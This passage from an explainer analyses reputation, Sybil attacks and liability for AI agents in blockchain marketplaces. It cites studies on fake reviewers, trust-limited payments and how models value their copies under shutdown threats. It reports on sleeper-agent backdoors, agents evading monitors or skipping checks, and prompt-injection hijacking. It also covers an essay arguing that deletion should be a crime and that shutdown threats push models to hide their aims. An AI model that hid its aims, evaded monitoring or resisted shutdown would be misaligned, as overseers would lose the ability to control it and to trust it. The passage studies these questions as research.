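The result also does not rule out formulas that measure trust outward from a chosen starting point. Suppose the importer trusts its bank up to 10 points, and the bank trusts the cheat up to 2. The cheat creates a thousand agents and trusts each of them up to 1,000. If each link limits how much trust can pass through it, at most 2 points can reach any of the thousand, however highly they rate each other. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which formulas based on paths or flows are proof against false identities.

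How much protection is possible also depends on what counts as a successful attack. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* revisits a 2011 proof that certain mechanisms could not prevent highly profitable Sybil attacks, and finds that the proof fails under a more rigorous definition of the attacker's benefit.

When scores depend on a chosen starting point, an excellent agent gets no score if nobody near that point has dealt with it. Two buyers with different starting points can also see different scores for the same agent, whereas the theory of indirect reciprocity relies on a shared opinion. A market could avoid this disagreement by giving everyone the same starting point, but whoever chose it would have a great deal of power.

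### False reviewers on ERC-8004

ERC-8004 does not require reviewers to prove that they were ever customers. In the first study of the standard across three blockchains, Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
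| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The study's abstract describes the agents in the second row as having a "live" service, but the classification only required their files to declare one, so the number of working agents may be even smaller. An empty registration is not necessarily fraudulent, because its owner may be reserving a name for later. Some platforms also register agents in bulk for their users. One, Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses. Registrations have continued to grow quickly. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts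 the total for blockchain-based AI markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026.

The ratings are harder to explain as honest feedback. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to any description of what they did, so it is hard to see what a customer could have been rating.

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who had funded them. An address normally needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee for posting a rating, so they looked up who had first sent each reviewer that currency, who had first funded that sender, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, even if the reviewers were active on different chains.

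Grouping reviewers by a shared funder can flag innocent people. Two strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange may share a funder, since exchanges often pay customers from ordinary wallets. The study excluded smart contracts as funders, but this does not rule out such wallets. The method can also miss a careful attacker who funds each false reviewer from a different source. Xiong and colleagues do not report an error rate, which would require a list of confirmed attackers. They call the groups "candidate" campaigns when they explain the method, but call the reviewers Sybils when they give their headline figures. Liu, who labelled suspicious reviewers in an earlier sample, warns that such labels are for screening and do not establish malice.

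The behaviour of the largest groups makes coincidence unlikely. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers traced to one funder had posted 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain, and 73 per cent of those ratings gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, a single operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The operator funded them through a smart contract, so the main screening method would have missed the connection.

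Software almost certainly wrote most of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and a large share of those on Base. The software's purpose is less clear. Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect from purchased praise, but lowered them by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether the ratings caused anyone to lose money.

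They also compared the scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found a correlation of only 0.05. This finding doesn't depend on identifying false reviewers. If both scores measured an agent's general quality, the correlation should be much higher. Reviewers on the two chains rate different things, which may partly explain the low correlation.

### How one entry can decide an average

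The standard's contract can calculate an agent's average rating, but a single extreme rating can easily manipulate this average. If an agent has nine ratings of 90, a rival can bring its average down to 0 by adding one rating of −810, which cancels the total of 810. Similarly, an agent with nine ratings of 20 needs only one rating of 720 to reach an average of 90.

In general, if an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating can move the average to any target τ. The required value is

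*v* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*.

A larger number of honest ratings offers almost no protection, because the attacker can outweigh them by entering a larger value. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to 0, and the contract accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction.

A ledger can prevent this by accepting only values from 0 to 100. An attacker would then have to post several ratings. Raising the average to τ takes

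*k* = *n*(τ − *m*) / (100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. For the agent with nine ratings of 20, reaching 90 takes 63 of them, which would cost 17 cents at Base's fees. Most agents have far fewer ratings or start closer to the target. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each chain needed just one more top rating to reach 90, so the cost of a single rating in the table above is also the typical cost of making an agent look trustworthy. Destroying a reputation is cheap too. To pull the most-rated agent below 90, a rival would need 171 ratings of 0, at a cost of about 46 cents.

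Using the median instead of the average forces an attacker to outnumber the honest reviewers. Outnumbering nine honest ratings takes ten false ones, which cost about 3 cents, and outnumbering 1,552 would cost about $4. Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme ratings, and either would be better than the present average. But needing a majority seriously hinders an attacker only if each additional reviewer is hard to create. Cairn's scores also broke down once dishonest raters approached half the population.

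The standard's specification warns that false identities can distort the plain average, and the contract requires the reader to choose which reviewers to count. A reader with a good list of reviewers has the kind of starting point that Cheng and Friedman's result allows. But according to Xiong and colleagues, the services meant to rate the reviewers do not exist yet.

### Proof of payment and limits per reviewer

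Requiring proof of payment would exclude most existing ratings. On each of the three chains, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings have neither a payment reference nor a link to a task. Some reviewers may have paid without recording it, but Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that agents there usually accept.

The ledger would also have to check the proof of payment, since reviewers can currently enter anything in that field. On Base, 92.6 per cent of the ratings that claimed a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among the ratings with no evidence.

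Real payments are cheap to stage as well. An attacker with $100 can send it from a false customer to its own agent and back again a thousand times. The ledger would then show $100,000 of real payments, but the attacker would have paid only transaction fees. If the marketplace kept 2 per cent of every payment, the same history would cost $2,000. That would deter someone hoping to steal $500, but not someone after the importer's $40,000.

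A rule that accepted only ratings backed by direct payments to an agent's registered wallet would also exclude honest customers. Of the 669 ratings on Base that gave a payment's unique code, 668 pointed to payments into the same escrow account, which holds the money until the agent finishes the job. The transfer doesn't identify the agent that will receive the money. The rule would reject these ratings, although escrow is a sensible precaution between strangers. It would also exclude customers who paid by bank transfer or used a free service.

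Limiting the influence of each reviewer helps against the simplest attacks. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times, and a limit of one rating per reviewer would have made 1,180 of those ratings useless. Because a reviewer could evade this limit by opening more accounts, Xiong and colleagues propose that all accounts funded from the same source share one limit. They would extend the ban on rating one's own agent in the same way.

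An attacker who knows this rule can buy currency through many unrelated accounts. This takes more effort, but someone with enough money can pay others to do it. The rule might also force a thousand honest customers of one exchange to share a single reviewer's influence. That mistake would be more serious in a working ledger, where it would suppress real customers' ratings, than in a research paper, where it only affects a percentage.

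### Charging for names

A registration fee makes it unprofitable to cheat and then take a new name, if the fee is more than a cheat can gain before others find out. Established agents can then treat newcomers well from the start. Friedman and Resnick point out that somebody receives the fee, whereas a deliberately slow registration process wastes everyone's time. But a fee excludes agents who would gain only a little from taking part.

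A single fee is hard to set for a market with both small and large jobs. At $20 a name, a new payment agent and fifty false customers would cost $1,020, which is little to someone planning to steal $40,000. But a $20 fee would be far too much for most of the agents on Base. Among those whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total. Their method misses some payments, but probably not enough to make a $20 fee reasonable.

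Xiong and colleagues prefer to charge for influence, either by requiring reviewers to post a bond or by weighting each rating in proportion to the business the reviewer has done. This makes large attacks more expensive without charging small agents much to join. But it gives rich customers more say than poor ones, and an attacker can still fake a history of business by paying itself.

A system could also limit each person to one name without revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick describe a certificate provider that gives each person a single identifier for each "arena", such as a group of related markets. Standard encryption keeps the identifier separate from the person's real name. A cheat could not start again under a new name in the same arena, but competitors would not learn who the cheat was or what they did elsewhere. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the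 principal, since one firm may have good reasons to run many agents.

This is the central certifier that Douceur's result calls for, and it is probably the strongest defence against false reviewers. It excludes anyone who lacks the documents the provider asks for. An attacker could still buy certificates from people who do not need them. If fifty people would sell theirs for $20 each, fifty false customers would cost about as much as under the registration fee.

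A certificate also does not stop a genuine customer, who has made a genuine payment, from selling a false rating. Friedman and Resnick describe an eBay buyer whose purchase had gone wrong. The seller sent him a cheque for more than the price of the item and asked him not to leave a negative comment. An identity check would not have revealed this, and the seller's record would not have shown that a complaint was missing.

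### Limiting the money at risk

AgentValve, a payment approval system by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much honest agents can lose to false identities, without trying to detect them. Each link of trust between two agents has a value in money. A payment can go ahead only if enough unused trust leads from the buyer to the seller, either directly or through other agents.

Suppose the importer's purchasing agent trusts a freight company's agent up to $500, and the freight company's agent trusts the payment agent up to $200. The purchasing agent can then pay the payment agent up to $200. While a $200 payment is open, it reserves $200 of trust on each link, so nobody else can rely on that trust. The buyer's report determines what happens next.

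| Buyer's report | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Positive | The reserved trust becomes available again, and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller worth $200 |
| Neutral, or no report before the deadline | The reserved trust becomes available again |
| Negative | Both links permanently lose $200 |

Suppose the payment agent's owner creates 10,000 false agents that trust each other up to millions of dollars. Any payment to them from an honest agent still has to cross a link on which an honest agent trusts one of the owner's agents. If the freight company's link is the only such link, honest agents can have at most $200 at risk at any moment. Without the reservation, the purchasing agent could send $200 to each of the 10,000 in turn.

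Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 false identities. The money at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities under two simple scoring systems, one that added up all positive ratings and one that added up the value of all reported business. It did not grow under AgentValve. That result follows from AgentValve's design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The two scoring systems were also easy to beat, since neither filtered its reviewers.

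A new seller has no links, so it can pay a non-refundable fee for a link of equal value from a "TrustRoot", an agent that the system assumes to be honest from the start. A cheat that pays $200 for a link and then steals $200 gains nothing. An honest seller can use the link to win its first customers, whose positive reports create more links. The fee is a form of Friedman and Resnick's dues, set in proportion to the amount at stake.

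A patient attacker can still make money. It could do honest work for 200 customers, earn a $200 link from each, and then cheat them all at once for a total of $40,000. The loss would stay within the limit, but only because the attacker's honest work had raised that limit. Bribing customers is less useful than on an ordinary ledger, because a bribed customer effectively joins the attacker's side, and other agents can lose no more through it than they had trusted it with.

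The biggest gap is failures that the buyer does not notice. If the payment agent skips its security checks and the buyer reports nothing, the trust becomes available again after the deadline and the agent can do the same to the next customer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to losses at any one time and not to the total over months. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to notice but also tie up trust that honest agents need.

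Attackers can also pose as buyers and use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. The damage depends on the longest chain of links the system allows. With chains of up to ten links, an attacker that has paid honest agents $100 can destroy at most $900 of trust. The attacker may end up spending less than $100, because a refund returns the money without removing the trust that the payment created. An attacker can also tie up trust without complaining, by leaving its payments unresolved until the deadline.

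AgentValve would turn away many honest buyers as well. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, then tried 100 payments of up to about $12. The system approved 13 per cent of them with the tightest limits on the number and length of routes, and 50 per cent with the loosest. It would have rejected 44 per cent under any limits because there was not enough trust between buyer and seller.

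The system did much better on artificial networks with six links per agent. It approved at least 98 per cent of payments when it could split each one between two routes of up to ten links. Zhang and colleagues expect real markets to become denser. But they placed the artificial links at random, and real agents may trade mostly within their own industry or country, which would leave fewer routes between strangers.

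The importer's payment would be difficult even in a dense network, because the agents along the way would have to trust each other with $40,000. For a payment of that size, it is probably easier to check the payment agent's legal identity and ask for a bond. For a service that costs a few cents, neither is worth doing. AgentValve's simplest payment would cost 4 to 21 cents in fees on Ethereum, so buyers of the cheapest services may have to rely on ratings and accept that some are false.

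## Can an agent that is easily copied or altered have a reputation?

Even if a ledger ensured that each name belonged to a real firm and each rating came from a real customer, the payment agent's operator could still replace its language model or rewrite its instructions overnight. It would then be a different agent with the same name and ratings. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that reputation cannot work for language-model agents at all, and that markets should constrain what agents do instead of rating them afterwards.

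### The case against

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that reputation needs, drawing on biology, game theory, economics and earlier research on software agents. They then name four features of language-model agents that undermine these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The agent that earned a rating is the one that carries it later | No fixed boundary, easy copying |
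| Costly identity | A cheat cannot cheaply start again | No fixed boundary, easy copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | No fixed boundary, changeable persona |
| Iteration | The same agent keeps coming back | No fixed boundary, changeable persona |
| Observability | Others can see what the agent did and learn something from it | No fixed boundary, changeable persona |
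| Memory | Both the agent and the community remember | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad record hurts the agent and changes its conduct | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and take note | Detachable memory, easy copying |

An agent has no fixed boundary because it combines a model, a prompt, a memory, tools and the software that connects them. The operator can replace any of these, and one name may refer to a team of agents running on different models. The persona changes easily too. In research that Hu and colleagues cite, telling a model to play a certain character made its output up to six times as toxic, and therapy-like or philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times as fast.

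An agent's memory can be separated from its model because the model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while it works. What the agent learns from a punishment is stored in its current context or in a separate database, which the operator can wipe and an attacker can corrupt. One attack planted false memories with 98.2 per cent success using only ordinary queries. Because agents are so easy to copy, an operator can also delete one with a bad reputation and start an identical one within seconds.

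Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which people cannot duplicate or leave behind, and which makes exclusion feel something like pain. Their paper takes its title from dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. Courts have never settled which of those states is responsible for a crime or bound by a contract. On this view, agents are a harder case because they don't even have a shared body.

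### A good record and a cheaper model

Suppose the payment agent has done 95 of its 100 jobs properly, which gives it a Beta score of 96/102, or 0.94. The operator then switches to a cheaper model that does only 60 per cent of jobs properly. After 20 more jobs, 12 good and 8 bad, the score is still 108/122, or 0.89. The score falls to 0.80 only after about 72 jobs under the new model, and the customers whose jobs failed, roughly 29 of them, will have relied on a score based mostly on the old model's work.

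Hu and colleagues call this "config-swap laundering", although it need not be dishonest. Companies that provide models over the internet often update them without notice, so an operator may not know that its agent has changed. A new prompt can do the same damage as a new model. For example, the operator can add an instruction to skip the account check on busy days without changing the agent's name, owner or model.

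ERC-8004 does not protect against this, because it attaches the record to a blockchain address and not to the software behind it. Someone can also imitate a well-regarded agent by training a model on its answers to many queries, then alter the imitation and let customers assume it is as reliable as the original.

### Constraining conduct in advance

Hu and colleagues propose a three-part alternative. Configuration binding ties an agent's identity cryptographically to its model, prompt, tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. A monitoring system compares the agent's behavior with a declared specification. If the agent departs from the specification, the system automatically restricts, quarantines or shuts it down.

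In the example, the new model would not match the registered configuration, so the market would re-evaluate the agent before the 72 jobs instead of during them. If the specification required an account check before every transfer, the monitor could also block any transfer that lacked one, whichever model was running. This combines the regimentation described in earlier sections with a check on the agent's make-up.

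It works for rules that someone can state beforehand and a program can verify. But the importer also has to choose between payment agents that all obey the rules, and some will be slower than others or worse at sorting out a rejected transfer. Past jobs are the natural evidence of these differences. Configuration binding also includes a reputation reset, which would be pointless if the agent had no useful reputation between changes. Hu and colleagues concede that agents may learn to evade behavioural monitoring, and that nobody has explored how the three parts would work together. Their proposal looks more like a way to repair reputation than a replacement for it.

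### Predicting conduct and deterring misconduct

A record can help a customer predict what an agent will do, and it can give someone a reason to behave well. Hu and colleagues recognise both functions, but the four features they describe affect prediction and incentives very differently.

For a reputation to predict behavior, the agent doing the next job only has to resemble the one that did the earlier jobs. A swapped model or an unstable persona breaks that resemblance, but fixed weights do not. An agent that never learns from its punishments is unlikely to reform, but it is also unlikely to pick up bad habits, so its record may stay accurate for longer than a person's would. Copying can even improve prediction, because if a hundred identical copies do one job each, a customer has a hundred observations of the same configuration. Crash-testing one car similarly gives information about every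 car of that model. But the copies have to stay alike, and different memories or conversations can make them behave differently.

An agent that behaves well until some condition is met is harder to predict. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models, called "sleeper agents", to switch to harmful behaviour on a trigger, and the hidden behaviour survived safety training. If a model steals only when more than $30,000 is at stake, a record of small transfers would not reveal this, even if nobody ever altered the model.

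Deterrence requires a decision-maker who can foresee a loss and act to avoid it. In the example, that decision-maker is the operator, who chose the cheaper model. Operators are people or companies that can remember past losses and lose money again, so a bad record can deter them even though the agent's weights are frozen.

Sometimes the agent itself makes the choice, for instance when it finds that it could finish the job sooner by skipping a check. Hu and colleagues hold that a sanction has to hurt. Under the theory of indirect reciprocity, an agent only has to choose the higher payoff, because the condition for cooperation, γ*b* ≥ *c*, contains only payoffs. Zhu and colleagues' donation game included models that helped only when recipients could report them. These models' weights were fixed throughout, and the result doesn't depend on whether the models can suffer.

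*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the same argument about legal penalties. An agent pursues goals and changes its approach when the current one becomes harder. A penalty will therefore influence an agent, conscious or not, if it obstructs the agent's goal and the agent learns of it in time to adjust.

Hu and colleagues answer that a threat written into an agent's context disappears when the context does. That matters less if the agent can read the ledger at the start of every session, because the record is then kept outside its context. But the agent does need a goal that lasts longer than the job. An agent that exists only to make one transfer loses nothing if its name attracts no customers next month, though its operator loses business.

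Companies have reputations even though they have no bodies. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu et al.) explains this by the fact that shareholders, executives and employees bear the consequences. If that is enough for a company, it should be enough for an agent with a solvent principal.

### Putting the record on the principal

A ledger could therefore record the operator's conduct as well as the agent's, so that the operator could not escape a bad record by swapping the model or deleting the agent. A shared record also increases the income an operator could lose. If an operator runs ten agents that each earn $200 a day, 20 days without work would wipe out the gain from a $40,000 theft. With a single agent, it would take 200 days.

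However, the shared record is a worse guide to any one agent. An operator with nine excellent agents and one careless one would look good on average, and the importer might hire the careless one. A record attached to the developer of the underlying model would be even less informative. Hu and colleagues report that most of the products in the *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of agents on the market, run on three families of models, so developer ratings would hardly distinguish them. A useful ledger would keep each agent's own record to help predict its behavior, and link it to the operator's record to deter misconduct.

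Alan Chan and colleagues proposed something similar in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). An agent's identifier would come with the deployer's identity, any safety certificates and a history of incidents. Hu and colleagues compare such identifiers to aircraft tail numbers but find the comparison misleading, because rebuilding an aircraft leaves physical traces and requires a new certificate, while replacing a prompt does neither. The deployer's name would help the importer after a bad swap but would not warn them beforehand.

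Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask whether agents should be able to trade their records, which would create a market for reputation. A buyer could then acquire the payment agent's record of 95 good jobs without having done any of them. If the ledger also showed the owner's record and the date of the sale, customers could at least see that the agent had a new owner.

The reply fails when the agent has no principal. Hu and colleagues describe three stages. In the first, which includes today's commercial services, agents have identifiable operators. In the second, agents delegate to other agents, and the person at the top of the chain may take the blame for acts that they could neither understand nor control. In the third, an agent has no principal, for example because its owner has abandoned it while it is still running, or because it pays for its own computing. Agents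 that control their own wallets already exist on blockchains. Hu and colleagues expect the later stages to become more common, but a market can refuse to admit agents without a principal.

### Recording the configuration

An attestation is a signed, checkable statement about an agent, such as which model and settings it runs. If every rating on the ledger carried a fingerprint of the configuration that did the job, readers could see where the old model's record ended. They would then have to decide how much of that record to keep. The table continues the example with Beta scores for two operators, one that switches to a worse model and one that switches to an equally good one.

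| | Keep the old record | Keep a tenth of its weight | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the swap | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 20 jobs later, new model right 60% of the time | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 20 jobs later, new model right 95% of the time | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

A reset protects customers best from the worse model, but it makes an honest operator look like a newcomer after every improvement. An operator might put off a security fix to protect its score. If the old record keeps a tenth of its weight, the honest operator loses little, and the worse model's score falls below 0.80 after about five jobs, instead of more than 72 without the discount. The right discount depends on how much the new configuration differs from the old and how much harm a failure would do.

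Hu and colleagues acknowledge that configuration binding has a granularity problem, because it is hard to decide which changes should reset an agent's record. Memory is part of the configuration, and it changes with every job. If every change caused a reset, no record would contain more than one job. If only a new model or prompt caused one, an operator could load the memory with instructions to skip checks and still keep the agent's record. A market would find it hard to separate ordinary notes about customers from instructions that alter conduct, because a language model processes both as text and either can affect what it does.

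Operators may also want to keep their prompts secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Hu and colleagues consider the most serious attempt to solve this problem, could let an operator prove that a configuration was unchanged without revealing it. An operator that rents a model from another company can attest to its own prompt but needs that company's cooperation to attest to the model. An agent can also behave differently even if its configuration hasn't changed, because an attacker can hijack it with a message hidden in an invoice. In the example, attestation would expose the swap and a rewritten prompt, but not the hijacking.

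### Making the owner liable

A bad record loses an operator future customers, whereas liability lets the victim claim money for harm already done. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law can hold people and firms to account partly because they are registered. Firms, for instance, must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. No such system yet exists for AI agents. One option is to require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or organisation legally accountable for everything the agent does.

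An agent that makes bank transfers should be fairly easy to register in this way. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that agents cannot use traditional financial services or enter binding agreements unless a legal entity sponsors them. That sponsor is an obvious candidate for liability.

Legal liability is also easy to assign when an operator swaps the model, since the operator could have tested the change first. It is harder to assign when nobody altered the agent and it invented a fraud by itself. Hadfield and Koh explain that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. Under ordinary agency law, a principal is liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority, and it is hard to say where that authority ends when the instruction was "go make $1 million". *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a founder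 who staffs a company with AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. Hadfield and Koh conclude that new rules on liability and agency will probably be necessary.

Those rules could make owners pay whether or not they were at fault. Arbel and colleagues welcome liability for owners but think it leaves a gap. They imagine a law that held only the employer responsible when an employee committed murder at work. The employer often couldn't have foreseen the murder, while the employee could have prevented it simply by not committing it. Likewise, an owner who checked every decision an agent made would lose the benefit of having an agent.

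Strict liability would still help in such cases. The importer would get its money back, and an owner facing the full cost of an agent's mistakes would be more careful about giving it access to $40,000. Owners would want insurance, but Hu and colleagues note that insurers do not yet have the statistics to price it.

### Letting agents own things

The other option Hadfield and Koh describe is to give agents legal personhood, as the law did for corporations. An agent could then sue and be sued in its own name, if it had assets a court could seize.

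Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court. Only acts that carry its digital certificate would count as its own, and the manager, an AI agent, could give subordinates limited permission to use the certificate. The A-corp would own the money and computing power that its agents need for their goals. A lawsuit would use up those resources, so the manager would have a reason to keep careless or disloyal agents away from the certificate. A-corps that chose their agents badly would eventually run out of money and disappear.

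Under this arrangement, the record belongs to the A-corp and survives a change of model, as a bank's reputation survives a change of staff. A manager that installed a careless model would put the A-corp's assets at risk. The importer would still want to know about the change, so an A-corp does not remove the need for attestation. An A-corp that owned only $5,000 could not repay most of the importer's $40,000 if it lost the money, so it would need capital or insurance on the scale of the bond calculated earlier. Selection among A-corps is also slow, because badly run ones do their damage before they go bankrupt.

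Owners might like that outcome. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that the more independence the law attributes to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. Arbel and colleagues partly meet this objection by requiring identifiable human owners, who could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The importer could then pursue the owners as well as the company. If the law protected the owners completely, the importer could often pursue only a company with no assets.

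*Against Coercion*, by the philosopher Sekatskaya (November 2026), goes much further. It argues that the threat of deletion or retraining gives capable models a reason to hide their aims. Sekatskaya would offer future agents a social contract. Deleting an agent would be a crime, and each agent would own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. In return, agents would pay taxes and bear legal liability. Her main reason is to prevent conflict between people and advanced AI, and she applies the proposal in full to agents with a lasting memory and a stable character.

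Reputation would be simpler for such an agent. Sekatskaya opposes changing an agent from outside without its consent, so the operator could not lawfully swap the payment agent's model, and the record would follow one continuing agent. Compensation would be harder, because she makes the ownership of weights and computing resources inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity. That would presumably prevent a court from seizing what may be the agent's most valuable assets. She also leaves open how to count agents that can be copied, so if an agent that owes $40,000 makes a thousand copies of itself, it is unclear whether one of them owes the money or all of them do.

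For now, owner liability fits the example better. It holds the party that made the swap responsible, and it doesn't require a court to decide what an agent is. Personhood or an A-corp would matter more for an agent whose conduct no owner can control. Some enforcement mechanisms may work with either option. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) claims that its scheme would, because it attaches obligations to whichever person the law recognises.

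### Do agents treat their copies as themselves?

Taking an agent's assets deters it only if the law has worked out which copies count as the same agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna and the police always blame Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. But if both twins are happy when either gets what she wants, punishing one is useless, because she will gladly confess while the other carries on. The law therefore has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

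In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to find out how current models approach this question. A model may give something up for another because it cares about the other, expects a favour in return or shares its goals, so Perrault and Wilder changed one condition at a time. If a model becomes more generous only when others can see its choices, reputation is a likely reason. If it treats two partners differently although they are the same for every practical purpose, self-interest cannot explain the difference.

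Each model was told that every instance in its environment paid 10 credits a round for computing and shut down if its balance fell below zero. The model then chose between two packages of work, which differed in what they gave to it and to another instance. Some choices would cause one of the two instances to shut down. In others, the pay was equal, but the model could give up tasks it preferred so that the other instance could have them. These choices involved tasks because tasks are less useful than credits for achieving other goals.

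The prompt described the other instance in various ways, such as a different model, a model with similar goals, or one that spent its spare credits on video games. Two descriptions, "your own continuation" and "a fork of you", specified the same weights and context and differed only in their label. Perrault and Wilder ran the experiment with private choices, with public choices, and in a "repeated evaluation" where the model learned that its score would be its average credits over many simulations.

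| Model | Private choices | Public choices | Repeated evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Most generous to its "continuation" | Gave others more credits and preferred tasks | Mostly maximised its own credits |
| GLM 5.3 | Broadly like Sol, with some concern for every partner's survival | More generous to models unlike itself | Less cooperative with all partners |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Generous to nearly everyone | Little change | Valued credits for its copies above credits for others |

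Sol valued a credit for its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals as highly as a credit for itself. But when its own shutdown would earn the other instance 10,000 credits, it usually accepted if that instance was a "continuation" and almost never if it was a "fork". Perrault and Wilder take this as a sign that Sol cares about instances it regards as close to itself, beyond any practical benefit. Sol was also often willing to let its continuation shut down in exchange for 100 credits, as if only the total mattered, which resembles the second pair of twins.

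Public choices are the closest the experiment comes to a reputation ledger. Sol and GLM gave more to others when future partners would see their choices, which supports the view that a record can influence an agent through its expected payoffs. But publicity did not make Sol any less willing to let a partner shut down. A ledger would have made little difference to Fable, because it was already generous in private.

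These results are more informative about the method than about how the models would behave in a market. The credits were imaginary, every choice took place in the first round, and no partner had a record yet. Perrault and Wilder stress that current models have no firm dispositions here and that a different framing can change their behaviour dramatically. The setting was also plainly artificial. GLM's reasoning referred to a test or simulation in 19 per cent of sampled private choices and 46 per cent of those in the repeated evaluation. Sol's reasoning summaries almost never mentioned one, but they also left out some of the clearest changes in its behaviour, so they are weak evidence that it did not recognise the test. In one condition, Fable refused 43 of 48 requests, leaving only five answers to analyse.

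The contrast between "continuation" and "fork" nevertheless matters for liability. Sol treated the two cases differently, even though the weights and context were identical and a court that inspected the software would have found no reason to distinguish them. In a real market, the operator would write the prompt containing the label, and so could influence which copies an agent was willing to sacrifice itself for. A rule that always counted copies as one agent, or always as several, would therefore sometimes punish the wrong agent.

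## Who would run these institutions, and who would check them?

Somebody has to decide which copies of an agent share a record, keep the ledger, hold the bonds and hear the appeals. The main candidates are a company that runs a marketplace, a blockchain protocol, an industry standards body and a state. The table shows how each would typically work, though real systems can mix them.

| | Private platform | Blockchain protocol | Standards body | State |
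|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The company | Developers, who build them into smart contracts | Working groups of companies and volunteers | Parliament and the ministries |
| Who can alter a record | The company | Nobody can erase an entry, but people can add to it | It keeps no records, so this depends on who uses the standard | The registry's staff, within the law |
| Who hears an appeal | The company's staff, or an arbitrator named in its terms | Nobody, unless the protocol adds a jury | Nobody; users of the standard make their own arrangements | An official, then a court |
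| What happens to a member that leaves | It usually loses its ratings | Its record stays public, but it can take a new address | It keeps any credentials it holds | It still owes its debts there |

If a ledger wrongly listed the payment agent as a thief, a platform running the ledger could delete the entry within minutes. It could also refuse, or delete a true entry about an agent it favoured. On a blockchain, the false entry would stay, with the agent's reply beside it. A standards body could only refer the agent to whoever ran the ledger. A court could order a correction, but probably months after the agent had lost its customers.

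In *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a way for disputes to be heard on blockchain systems, modeled on Kleros, a service in which jurors recruited online vote on cases. Each agent would have a non-transferable identity, and rulings against it would follow it to other platforms and countries. They compare this to maritime law, which can hold a ship liable even when its owners are distant or unknown. But a court can seize a ship in port, whereas a ruling against software has an effect only if the agent has deposited money or if other platforms refuse to deal with it.

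A state can also set minimum rules for platforms without running a ledger itself. Estonia's parliament has done this for couriers and taxi drivers. As ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers* reports, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. If the worker asks for a review of an automated decision, the platform has 14 days to correct its mistake or pay compensation. A similar rule could protect the owner of a suspended agent.

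### What a platform gains from cheats

A platform that takes a commission on every sale earns money from dishonest sellers as well as honest ones. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, worked out when these commissions give the platform a reason to inflate ratings.

In their model, buyers see only whether the platform has labelled a seller good or bad. The platform labels a fraction α of honest sellers and a fraction β of cheats as good. An honest sale earns each side *r*, which is less than 1. A dishonest sale earns the cheat 1 and costs the buyer 1. Sellers pay a commission *c* on each sale and gradually switch to whichever behaviour earns more.

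If nearly everyone is honest, buyers ignore the labels and cheats multiply. Once cheats are common enough, buyers avoid sellers with bad labels, which favours honest sellers. The market settles where buyers are indifferent about a seller with a bad label. The share of honest sellers is then

(1 − β) / [*r*(1 − α) + 1 − β],

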